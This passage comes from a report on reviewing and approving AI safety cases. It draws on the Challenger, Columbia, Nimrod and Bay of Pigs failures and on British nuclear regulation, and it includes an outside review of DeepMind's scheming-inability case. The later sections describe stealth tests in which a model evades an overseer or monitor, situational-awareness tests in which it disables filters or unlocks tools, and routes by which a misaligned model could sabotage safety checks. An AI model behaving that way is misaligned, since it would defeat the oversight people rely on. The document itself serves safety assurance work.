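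A few weeks later, officers who inspected the exiles' training camp put the odds against a surprise landing at about 85 to 15 and reported that the operation would fail without surprise. The Chiefs omitted these odds from their next report to Kennedy, writing that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success".

The arguments for the plan also fell behind as the plan changed. The original landing site was attractive partly because a beaten force could escape into nearby mountains. Kennedy wanted a quieter site, and the CIA chose the Bay of Pigs, which was surrounded by swamps and 80 miles from the mountains. According to Bates and Rosenbloom, nobody pointed this out to him, and senior officials overlooked the Chiefs' continued preference for the first site.

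The Chiefs received the final version of the plan two days before the landing and never assessed it together. According to the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the later inquiry's report to Kennedy concluded that they had given others the impression of approval by going along with the plan. Their chairman, General Lemnitzer, insisted that they had only appraised it. He also defended a 20-minute briefing they had received in March, arguing that a well-organised military briefing could cover a great deal in that time. Admiral Burke, another of the Chiefs, told the inquiry that he felt uneasy about "being briefed instead of having something in writing". The inquiry's draft had mentioned both the 20-minute briefing and the Chiefs' "de facto approval", but the final report omitted them after Lemnitzer objected.

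A more candid report might not have stopped the invasion. Some of the Chiefs blamed its failure on late changes, especially the cancellation of an air strike. Still, Kennedy later said he had not known enough to ask the right questions, and he ordered the Chiefs to give him their views "direct and unfiltered".

### Challenger and Columbia

NASA had an orderly process for approving launches in January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. Contractors certified their parts in writing, and managers at each higher level reviewed the certificates, up to a final review about two weeks before launch. The accident happened because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Thiokol, which made the boosters, had at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, and the forecast for the launch was about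 26°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that, despite these reviews, the people who approved the launch did not know about Thiokol's initial advice or the recent problems with the O-rings.

Since 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a seal failed in 1985, NASA put a formal constraint on later launches. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row. His superiors at the two highest levels knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone and that the concern was in the record, but the Commission found no mention of it in several inches of paper from the reviews for Challenger's last flight. The Commission also said that NASA had "minimized" the joint problems in briefings to management as the problems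 grew worse.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that they were worried about the cold. Two NASA managers on the first call understood them differently. Judson Lovingood heard a recommendation to delay and thought the programme manager should know. Stanley Reinartz decided not to take the matter higher because he thought the engineers were raising questions to look into. A written sentence stating Thiokol's recommendation would have settled which of them was right.

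During a second call, the engineers presented charts of past damage to the seals. The worst damage had occurred on a cold flight, but a seal had also leaked at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the link with temperature. The charts left out the flights without damage. The Commission later included them and found damage on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. The statistician Edward Tufte has argued that the full data would probably have changed the decision. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an analysis on the site of the safety consultancy Aerossurance, cautions that it is unclear how much of the data anyone had collected in one place.

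After NASA challenged the charts, Thiokol's managers met privately and reversed their recommendation without seeking their engineers' agreement. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, later testified that they had found themselves trying to prove that the booster would not work, and could not. This reversed the usual burden of proof, under which the contractor had to show that the booster was ready. Under that rule, the engineers' doubts would have been enough to postpone the launch.

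Seventeen years later, foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members. Engineers had to judge the damage while the crew was in orbit, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reproduced one of the slides they showed managers. Its title referred reassuringly to "conservatism" in the test data. Small type at the bottom gave the foam's volume as about 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. The Board thought a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives.

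The slide did not cause the accident, and managers had grown used to foam strikes because earlier flights had survived them. But the warning was on the slide and easy to miss, so including every fact in a briefing is not enough. If Larch 2's testers had examined tasks 640 times easier than a real attack, that fact should be the title of the briefing slide.

### What structured handovers can do

The best evidence that a template can reduce such losses comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift. In a method called I-PASS, the departing doctor covers how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a to-do list, and plans for what might go wrong. The arriving doctor then repeats the main points back.

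A trial in nine children's hospitals, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014, covered 10,740 admissions. After the hospitals introduced I-PASS, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. The handovers did not take significantly longer.

The researchers compared each hospital before and after the change, without a separate control group, so other improvements could explain some of the fall. Harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, which is some evidence that patients had not simply become easier to treat. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation of handovers and a publicity campaign, so the trial is better evidence for the whole programme than for the template.

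A 2023 study of 32 hospitals extended I-PASS to other specialties and found that harm linked to handovers fell by 47%. It was a before-and-after comparison, and its figures came from doctors' own reports, which are less reliable than a systematic search of patients' records.

These results apply only in part to AI companies. Doctors hand over patients every day and often find out within hours if they have missed something, while a company approves a few major models a year and may never learn which doubts its approvers didn't hear. The doctors on both sides of a handover also want the patient to recover, whereas an AI developer's staff may want the approvers to say yes. A template is better at preventing forgetfulness than at countering that motive.

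### When the safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the case was full of errors and that careful work would have revealed the danger of fuel reaching hot pipes. Because the Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years, everyone involved assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as a matter of documenting this.

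BAE Systems, which wrote most of the case, left over 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% or so "unclassified". It presented the work to the Ministry of Defence as complete without disclosing these figures, and neither the ministry's own team nor its independent adviser, QinetiQ, discovered them. Far more information was lost this way than through three summaries that each keep 60% of the doubts, even though the process was designed for safety.

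Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand, and written by people who knew the aircraft. He also preferred the name "risk case", which might discourage writers from assuming that the system is safe. A form with a space for the number of open hazards would have made BAE's omission harder, since somebody would have had to leave the space blank or enter a false figure. But no form would have made the writers look for hazards they did not believe existed.

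### An approval form for Larch 2

After the reviewers advise against public release, the developer of Larch 2 asks for permission to offer it to vetted security firms for three months. The approvers get a short form with the full case attached:

| Field | Entry | Loss it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Decision sought | Permit a three-month release to 20 named security firms. Without a written yes, there is no release. | Silence passing for approval |
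| Claim | During the three months, the release creates less than a 1 in 1 million chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people and that would not have happened without the model. | A number becoming an adjective |
| Scope | The current version, used by identified staff at those firms, with web search, a code sandbox and the firms' own tools. Filters block biology requests. No fine-tuning. | Evidence for a narrow release supporting a wider one |
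| Strongest contrary evidence | Larch 2 broke into 3 of 40 practice networks modelled on hospitals, without human help. A criminal with a stolen account could use this ability. | Bad news hidden in an appendix |
| Unresolved defeaters | 4 of 12 remain. (1) Test requests do not represent all cyberattacks. (2) Nobody knows how quickly a firm would notice a stolen account. (3) Nobody has measured what trained biologists would gain if they got past the filters. (4) In some tests, Larch 2 remarked that the task looked artificial. | Doubts dropped from summaries |
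| Dissent, in the dissenter's words | "I would refuse. We loosened the limit on risk after we failed to meet it, and we have never tested our response to a stolen account." | Disagreement settled lower down |
| Changes since the last version | Security firms replace the public as users. The limit on risk is 40 times looser, at 1 in 1 million for three months instead of 1 in 10 million for a year. | Old arguments surviving a change of plan |
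| Conditions | Users log in with a physical key. The developer records all use and can cut off any firm within an hour. | Safeguards that exist only as intentions |
| Expiry | Three months after release, or at once if the developer adds a tool, trains the model further or finds a jailbreak that works on most requests. | Approval outlasting its evidence |

The internal reviewers, not the safety-case team, should choose the strongest contrary evidence and list the defeaters on the form, because the team has spent months arguing that the release is safe. The dissenter writes the dissent, and nobody edits it except to remove secrets that an approver may not see. If there is no dissent, the reviewers name the people they asked, because "none" could also mean that they asked nobody.

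The total of 12 defeaters may be the most useful number in the form, because approvers who see only the four open ones can't tell whether somebody resolved the other eight or left them out. Reviewers should number each defeater when they first record it and account for every one at the end. For each resolved defeater, they should cite the document that settles it, much as the FBI keeps an accuracy file to support the factual statements in a surveillance application.

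The field for changes would have helped in 1961, when the landing site moved away from the mountains. To fill it in, the writer has to check which earlier arguments depended on the old plan. Here the field also forces the developer to disclose that it has loosened the limit on risk. The approvers may accept the looser limit, but they should know they are doing so.

The approvers also need time to read the form, so they should receive the final text several working days before they decide. Any later change to the claim, scope or conditions should restart that period. A meeting is useful for asking questions, but the approvers should vote on the written text. Otherwise two of them may leave with different ideas of what the reviewers recommended, as Lovingood and Reinartz did.

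The form's main weakness is that it is itself a summary. A manager who wants the release could meet every requirement by entering bland contrary evidence and four harmless defeaters. The approvers should therefore sometimes choose a defeater at random, including supposedly resolved ones, and ask its author to explain it in person. This will show them whether the form matches the case, and staff preparing the next form will know that approvers may check it.

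### Testing whether the approvers understand

Approvers may not understand a safety case even if every doubt reaches them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system. They think this is less true now that companies work faster and use AI to produce documents, which can look coherent even if nobody understood them.

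One proposal is for each approver to write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case whose top-level claim is that the approver understands enough to make the decision. Four smaller claims support it: that the approver understands the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of an alternative. An approver could satisfy the first three and still overlook a better option. For instance, they might understand the case for giving Larch 2 to security firms without asking whether a weaker model would serve those firms just as well.

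For each of the four, the approver has to show five abilities:

- reason from the evidence to the main claims
- explain the argument in his or her own words
- predict how it would change if, say, a piece of evidence turned out to be weak
- challenge it with plausible defeaters
- revise it, by describing what would have to change for the case to support the decision

Nobody can do all this for every technical detail. Barrett and colleagues let an approver defer to specialists if the approver understands what part their work plays in the argument and gives good reasons for trusting them. The approver also lists what he or she does not understand and records whether the decision depends on each item. For example, an approver of Larch 2 may not know how the misuse filter works internally, which is acceptable if only the filter's measured performance matters to the decision. But if the approver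 does not understand why the case counts only novices as a danger in biology, he or she must learn the reason, justify relying on someone else's judgement, or decline to decide.

The approver also records any feeling of unease and looks for its cause, such as an awkward fact that somebody has played down. If the unease remains after the search, the approver writes it up as a defeater. This process would have given Admiral Burke a way to record his discomfort in 1961.

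The proposal includes tests to prevent an approver from simply signing a well-written statement. The approver might have to rewrite part of the formal argument as a plain narrative, defend the case without AI help, or find the flaw in a plausible automated answer.

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two scenarios. In the first, a fictional robotics company wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people, and the danger is that the agent might be scheming. The researchers analysed this by considering the roles of the people involved and drew on Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming. For the second scenario, they chose the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because the uncertainty and the stakes are far higher.

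They report that the method could be applied to both and that it improved the work itself. Looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. For example, they widened the description of the system when a doubt led them to a new dependency. They also found that a company in the robot maker's position would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which AI developers do not currently provide to customers.

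However, no one took the tests that the researchers devised for approvers. The trial therefore gives no evidence that the tests can distinguish an approver who understands a case from one who has prepared good answers, or that approvers who pass make better decisions. Both scenarios were also paper exercises carried out by people who had helped develop the method, with no deadline and no product waiting for release. A real company would also need someone who could tell its chief executive that he or she had failed the test.

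For a three-month release of Larch 2, a full statement from every approver may be more work than the evidence for the method justifies. An easier version would use the I-PASS step in which the arriving doctor repeats the main points back. Before voting, each approver would explain to the reviewers, without notes or staff, what the developer is asking for, which open defeater worries them most, and what would happen if that defeater were true. The reviewers would correct mistakes on the spot and attach the answers to the form.

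## Running the internal review and recording the decision

British nuclear sites offer a working model of internal review. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each site's licence, which it sets out in its *Licence condition handbook* (2017). The operator writes its own safety case, has its own staff challenge it, and takes advice from a committee. An AI company could copy this process but would still lack an outside regulator with the power to shut it down.

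### Who can stop what on a British nuclear site

A nuclear operator's independent assessors review new safety cases and changes to old ones, in more depth where the danger is greater. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) describes what inspectors should look for in these assessors. The assessors should be free to examine anything that affects safety, take concerns to the top of the organisation, and advise managers to halt work. The operator's rules should require the assessors' agreement before major steps, such as returning a plant to service. If the assessors send managers a letter of concern, the managers should reply formally and record their reasons if they decide not to act.

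The nuclear safety committee takes a broader view and leaves the detailed checking to the assessors. It has at least seven members, and five must attend each meeting, including one who is independent of the operator. According to ONR's *Licence Condition LC 13*, the committee only gives advice, because senior managers are responsible for the decision. It can still recommend that they reject a safety case it finds inadequate. If managers reject its advice, they must notify ONR and explain why. ONR counts a comment as advice only if ignoring it could seriously harm safety or breach the licence.

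ONR can set hold points, where work stops until ONR consents in writing.

| Body | Role | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessors | Check safety cases and inspect the site | Steps that need their agreement under the operator's rules; otherwise they can only advise a halt |
| Nuclear safety committee | Advises on cases and on safety generally | Nothing, but ONR learns when managers reject its advice |
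| Senior managers and board | Decide for the operator | Any activity on the site |
| ONR | Regulates the site | A change, a stage of work or a whole plant, with no restart until it consents |

ONR warns its inspectors that a committee can comply with the licence condition and still be ineffective. The independent adviser for the Nimrod aircraft did not discover that many of its hazards were still open. The British model offers sensible rules, but it doesn't prove that internal review works.

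### Freezing the version and setting the timetable

The developer first freezes everything the reviewers will judge: the model's weights, its filters and tools, its standing instructions, and the text of the safety case. It then computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the contents change, so anyone can later check whether the released version is the one the reviewers saw.

Larch 2's developer repairs the filters every day, so it cannot freeze everything, but it can freeze the repair procedure, including the tests that each repair must pass. If engineers want to make any other change during the review, even one that improves safety, the reviewers should decide which claims it affects and examine those again.

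The developer must also choose whether to fix the release date or the length of the review. A fixed date helps customers plan and stops reviewers from asking for endless tests, but any delay in training then shortens the review. *LC22*, ONR's guide to changes at existing plants, avoids this for ONR's own assessment by requiring schedules that leave ONR enough time after the operators' internal review has finished. An AI developer could set a minimum number of working days for its review, starting when the reviewers receive the complete file, and let the release date move.

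### Choosing the reviewers

ONR considers someone independent if they don't manage the activity, have no vested interest in it, and did not help develop the idea. The rule is stricter for independent committee members, who cannot benefit from the operator except through their committee fees. This rule excludes employees, directors and consultants. A retired employee may serve, but not as the only independent member.

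By this standard, no employee of an AI company is independent, especially one whose shares would gain value from a successful launch. Employees who neither built Larch 2 nor wrote its safety case are still useful reviewers because they know the systems and can find the records. The developer should add outside reviewers on fixed fees, and no reviewer's pay should depend on the release.

A standing panel remembers the commitments made in earlier cases, and a manager who wants a release cannot choose its members. However, it may gradually adopt the assumptions of the people whose work it reviews. An ad hoc panel brings fresh views and the right specialists, but its members may never have reviewed a safety case. British operators have standing committees whose membership changes as a plant moves from construction to operation and decommissioning. A small standing panel could add a virologist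 and a security tester for the Larch 2 case.

The reviewers could report to the chief executive, who can act the same day but often wants the release too. The board can overrule the chief executive, but it meets only periodically and gets most of its information from managers. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) prefers that reviewers report to the most senior safety director and, through that director, have direct access to the board. That access depends on one person, so an AI company should also let the lead reviewer write to the board without permission, and require the board's consent to dismiss the lead reviewer.

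### Writing a counter-case

The reviewers search each step of the case for defeaters and then write a counter-case, a short structured argument that the release is not safe enough. For the proposed release of Larch 2 to security firms, they might argue that a criminal with a stolen account could attack a hospital before anybody noticed. As evidence, they would cite the three hospital-style practice networks that the model broke into and the fact that nobody has tested the developer's response. The counter-case shows how these problems could combine to kill people, which a list of separate defeaters would not.

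Reviewers who have to argue against a release may exaggerate or treat the work as a formality. Psychologists have compared assigned devil's advocates with people who really disagree. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone preferred the same option, in others one member disagreed, and some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from mainly seeking information that supported their preference. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) likewise found that role-playing could not match the effect of a genuine dissenter.

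The developer should ask potential reviewers privately what they think of the release and have one who would reject it write the counter-case. If none of them would reject the release, the developer can assign someone to write the counter-case, but should expect less from it.

### Private judgements before discussion

The reviewers should also write down their judgements before they meet. The virologist and the security tester will each know things the other doesn't, and groups are bad at combining such knowledge. Researchers study this by giving each member of a group some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, so the group must pool them to find the best option. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 of these studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best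 option than groups whose members all had every fact.

Announcing votes at the start can make the group's decision worse. In four experiments reported in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (2010), Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who first learned the others' preferences paid less attention to the information and made worse decisions. But a group should still discuss its disagreements. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, describes an experiment with 135 groups of three. Groups whose members initially disagreed found the best option more often than groups that agreed on a wrong one, even when no member had started with the right answer.

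A secretary could reconcile these findings by collecting each reviewer's vote and reasons but circulating only the reasons before the meeting. The experiments used invented problems with a known best answer, and nobody's career depended on the result. It is therefore uncertain how much this would help a real release review, but it would take very little effort.

### Returning the case for repair

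If the reviewers find a defeater they cannot resolve, they return the case to its writers, who may need new evidence, a stronger safeguard or a narrower scope. The reviewers should describe the fault and the evidence that would satisfy them, and leave the solution to the writers. The reviewers could probably draft the repair fastest because they understand the fault, but they would then be reviewing their own idea, which ONR's definition of independence rules out.

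Several rounds of revision can make reviewers want the safety case to succeed. Someone who has not seen the earlier drafts should therefore read the final version before it goes to the approvers. The reviewers should also keep every draft they send back, so that the approvers can check whether the developer fixed a fault or just reworded the claim.

### Voting on the release

The approving body receives the repaired case and the counter-case together, with the approval form on top. The body's voting rule affects which mistakes it will make. Suppose five approvers vote independently. Each has a 60% chance of noticing a fatal flaw and voting no if the case has one, and a 10% chance of wrongly voting no if the case is sound.

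| Needed for approval | Chance that a flawed case passes | Chance that a sound case fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 32% | 1% |
| Unanimity | 1% | 41% |

These figures hold only if the votes are independent. If all five rely on the same briefing and miss the same flaws, a flawed case passes 40% of the time under either rule. Requiring unanimity also puts pressure on the last person who objects, who may give in because the release depends on their vote.

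A reasonable compromise is to approve by majority but let any approver send the case back once for a specific test. With independent approvers, there is a 99% chance that at least one notices the flaw, and a mistaken objection only delays the decision by the length of the test. Under this rule, the person who dissented over Larch 2 asks the developer to test its response to a stolen account. In the exercise, staff take three days to notice the misuse, then cut off the account within 40 minutes. The approvers then vote four to one for the release, on condition that the developer first installs automatic alerts for unusual use and repeats the exercise successfully.

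The company also has to decide whether the internal reviewers can veto a release or only give advice. If they only advise, managers remain responsible for the decision, and reviewers can speak freely without worrying that every objection will stop the product. If reviewers have a veto, managers may look less hard for faults themselves. But advice is easy to ignore if nobody outside the company hears about it. British nuclear committees can be purely advisory partly because the regulator, ONR, learns whenever their advice is rejected. An AI company without a comparable regulator should let its reviewers hold a release until the board overrules them in writing, with a copy to an external reviewer.

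### Recording the decision

British nuclear committees normally give advice only at a properly constituted meeting, and the operator sends the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) a full record within 14 days. ONR expects the chair to sum up the discussion and formally record any disagreement. Operators must keep licence records for 30 years unless ONR approves a different period.

The record for Larch 2 should give the hashes of the reviewed files, each approver's vote, any dissent in full, and the reasons for accepting each open defeater. Each condition also needs an owner and a way to check it:

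> Condition 3: Staff can cut off any firm within an hour of an alert. The head of security operations is responsible. The reviewers will hold an unannounced exercise every month. If an exercise fails, all access stops until the approving body has met.

British operators may arrange a faster review for urgent safety proposals that cannot wait for a committee meeting, but not for commercial convenience. They consult as many committee members as they practically can, then take the proposal to a full meeting as soon as possible. An AI company could use a similar procedure to block a new jailbreak, but not to match a competitor's release date.

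### What reopens an approval

ONR expects operators to grade each change by the harm it could do if it were badly designed or carried out, generally assuming that no safety system would prevent that harm. Changes in the highest category usually need ONR's prior approval, while ONR should not normally need to consider minor ones. Under this grading rule, the developer of Larch 2 could not classify a new tool as a minor change on the grounds that its filters would probably catch any misuse.

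| Event | Effect on the approval of Larch 2 |
|---|---|
| The developer adds a tool, such as control of a computer | The approval ends; the new tool needs a new case |
| Another security firm wants access | The approvers must amend the list of named firms |
| The developer wants to open the model to the public | A new case |
| Somebody steals an account or publishes a jailbreak | The developer suspends the affected access while reviewers check every claim that relied on the failed safeguard |
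| Better prompts or tools take the model beyond the forecast allowance | The approval ends, even if weeks remain |
| Three months pass | Access stops unless the approvers have renewed it |

A company could avoid writing a new safety case by making a large change in small steps, for instance by giving a few more firms access every week until almost anyone can use the model. ONR's inspectors check that operators have not split serious changes in this way, and where necessary they expect a single proposal for the whole series. Operators also keep a register of current and planned changes so that these don't conflict.

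Suspending a deployment should be easier than resuming it. Once the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has directed an operator to shut down a plant, the operator needs the regulator's consent to start it again. An AI company could let any engineer on duty suspend access to a model, but allow only the approving body to restore it.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes semi-automated updates to the safety case. The developer would attach measurable indicators to the case's claims, such as the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests. When an indicator passed its limit, software would identify the affected claims for people to revise. The paper demonstrates the method on the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. This system would reduce the considerable work of updating a case by hand, but the developer would have to build it and maintain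 the links between claims and data. The system would also miss any danger that nobody had thought to measure.

### How much review slows a release

Suppose Larch 2's reviewers take 20 working days to test the model and write the counter-case, the writers take ten to repair the safety case, and the approvers take five to read it. These steps would delay the release by seven weeks. During that time, a competitor could win customers, and security firms would have to search for software flaws without the model's help.

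There is little evidence on how long reviews delay AI releases. Buhl and colleagues give no figures for the costs of risk management or documentation, but they argue that a safety case adds risk-management costs only for developers who were not already managing risk to a high standard, and that templates can make documentation cheaper. The available figures, on the computing overhead of OpenAI's monitoring and on offshore operators' compliance costs, do not measure delay. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September 2026 followed an incident, so poor safety can also cause delays.

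Reviewers can shorten the wait by reading drafts while the developer is still training the model, though early involvement may make them less independent. Matching the depth of review to the risk of each change also saves time, because a correction to the user manual shouldn't need a seven-week review. But if a company can meet its release date only by skipping the counter-case, it should delay the release.

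### Signs that a review is failing

A review that has never refused a case may be too lenient, but a short record is weak evidence of that. If reviewers have considered eight cases and refused none, the 95% upper bound on their refusal rate is about 31%. Counting the cases they returned and the safeguards that developers changed as a result is more informative, as HSE's assessors could do for offshore platforms. A company that has withdrawn one of its own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, has at least shown that it can refuse.

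Unchecked conditions are a clearer warning, because the approvers relied on them when they gave approval. ONR's inspectors look for a similar problem by counting changes that an operator has finished but never formally closed. They also check how often internal committee members send deputies, who do not count towards the quorum. An AI company could publish how many conditions are overdue for checking.

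Reviewers who have only a few days cannot run a test that takes three weeks, so their approval may mean only that they found no faults in the paperwork. A late version change is worse, because the released model may not be the one they reviewed. Comparing the two models' hashes will reveal the change, but someone with the authority to stop the release has to do this beforehand.

ONR allows operators to invite a member of another operator's committee to observe a meeting, and ONR inspectors may also attend. AI companies could exchange observers too, if they can protect their secrets. They could also occasionally insert a serious error into a case before review, such as a test result from an older model, and see whether the reviewers find it. If the reviewers miss it, the company should re-examine the cases those reviewers recently approved.

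## Reviewing a published case from outside

Internal reviewers can ask for any document they need, but outsiders usually have only what the developer publishes. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's most capable model, could not cause severe harm by scheming. Six outsiders examined this argument, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) records what they did at each step.

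### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind did not try to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no harmful goals of its own, which would be much harder. It argued that the model could not do severe harm even if it had them, because it would need two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get round basic oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out how and where the model is running, and to use that knowledge. The argument runs as follows:

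```
Premise 1   Severe harm requires top human-level stealth AND basic situational awareness
Premise 2   Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth OR basic situational awareness
Conclusion  Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned
```

For the first premise, DeepMind considered whether a model might sabotage code, research or people's decisions. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled employees to succeed. It also cited what it called expert consensus that a scheming model needs at least basic situational awareness.

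The second premise rests on 16 tests, five of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking company rules, as long as an overseer doesn't catch it. Other stealth tests check whether it can hide what it has done or phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it. In most of the awareness tests, the model has to notice and change a setting that is blocking its task, such as a swear-word filter that stops it from writing an angry email.

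DeepMind gave the results in its technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The model had 50 attempts at each test. It never succeeded at eight of the eleven awareness tests, and its best result was 42%, on a test in which it had to give itself access to disabled tools. It did better at stealth. It rarely succeeded at three of the five tests, but it scored about 44% on Decision Sabotage and 35% on Oversight Pattern, which was similar to human performance. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the model's poor situational awareness.

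### How the reviewers worked

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0 and each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Robin Bloomfield was one of them, but some of the others had never worked on a safety case. Phuong clarified the top-level claim before they began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had much less contact with the developer than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

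The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, which Leveson recommends to counter the writers' confirmation bias. After some background reading, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then examined the case's scope and logic, drew a model of the system, and worked out how that system could cause harm. Next, some members weighed the evidence while others looked for counter-examples. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases.

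The reviewers first read the case alone. Together, their notes from this reading contained many of the faults that the team later documented, and the reviewers could see that the case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more faults.

At the end, the team went back to these notes and found a few doubts that nobody had developed. One, which deserved more of their time, was whether DeepMind had made an inability argument at all. Such an argument normally needs no assumptions about safeguards, but this one assumes oversight good enough to catch anyone less stealthy than the most skilled people. If the oversight is weaker than that, a low stealth score offers little protection.

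### What the case left undefined

DeepMind's case does not define "severe harm". In a separate paper on AGI safety, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to choose their own definition, which was a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

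The top-level claim is also broader than the argument. It covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, while most of the paper concerns harm through scheming. As the reviewers understood it, DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. That assumption makes the case depend even more on oversight.

It is unclear what system the claim covers. A working AI agent consists of a language model, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory, and the people and monitors that watch it. The reviewers divided such an agent into eleven parts and objected that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. This slightly overstates the problem, since DeepMind's tests included extra software that helped the model reason and plan, though a working agent would have much more. A prompt that describes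 the company's network, or a memory that builds up over weeks, could give the agent awareness that the model lacks in a short test.

DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", but didn't explain whether this meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. If it meant all of Google, the model might help write code for Android or Chrome, which billions of people use. The paper also doesn't specify which teams would use the model or who would oversee it.

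The case has only an informal time limit. DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's "immediate successors" within four months, but named no measurable change that would invalidate it sooner. This is a serious gap for abilities that developers are working to improve.

The reviewers could not tell whether the case had informed the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only research. The model card cited the case, but version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. However, that version dates from September 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, version 2.0 had been in force since February, so it applied when the company released the model.

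The technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, which the reviewers do not cite, partly answers the question. In it, DeepMind used the stealth and awareness tests to conclude that the model had not reached a critical level for deceptive alignment, and cited the model's limited situational awareness as evidence that the risk of severe harm was low. The tests were therefore part of DeepMind's published safety assessment, but outsiders still can't tell whether the people who approved the release read the full argument, or would have refused approval if the argument had failed.

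### Defeaters and routes to harm

Two reviewers each checked the logic of one branch of the argument, then criticised the other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already acknowledged, including that an AI may act too fast for its overseers and that economic pressure may lead a company to weaken oversight. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing these doubts, but it neither resolved them nor estimated the remaining risk, so the reviewers considered the case incomplete.

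They also objected to the "or" in the second premise, and wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities. The "or" is logically valid, since a model that lacks one of two necessary abilities cannot succeed. But showing that both are missing would give some protection if the first premise turned out to be wrong. DeepMind would have struggled to show this, because the model performed about as well as people on two of the stealth tests.

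The reviewers then described four ways that a model used inside the company could lead to severe harm:

- A misaligned model weakens safety systems, perhaps by making a code checker skip certain files, and a later model exploits the gap.
- Staff hand over so much work to AI that they no longer understand their own systems.
- A misaligned model does the damage itself through a series of steps that each look harmless.
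- An employee gives the model too much access by mistake.

The second and fourth routes don't require stealth or situational awareness. They count against DeepMind's broad top-level claim, but not the narrower claim about scheming. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox with unrestricted internet access. OpenAI made a similar mistake with a misconfigured network service in September 2026.

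The reviewers concluded that the case needed very rigorous evidence, based on the severity of these harms, the number of people exposed and doubt about whether the harms could be controlled. The same combination would trigger the strictest requirements in the car or aircraft industry. However, the reviewers used their own judgement to rate how plausible each route was, without knowing what controls DeepMind had in place.

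### Counter-examples to the central premise

DeepMind supported its first premise with the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Its diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as support for this claim, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI with employees. They gave two accidents as counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the cost to the British economy at up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, staff made a change through an approved route, without needing to hide anything, and ordinary controls failed to stop it.

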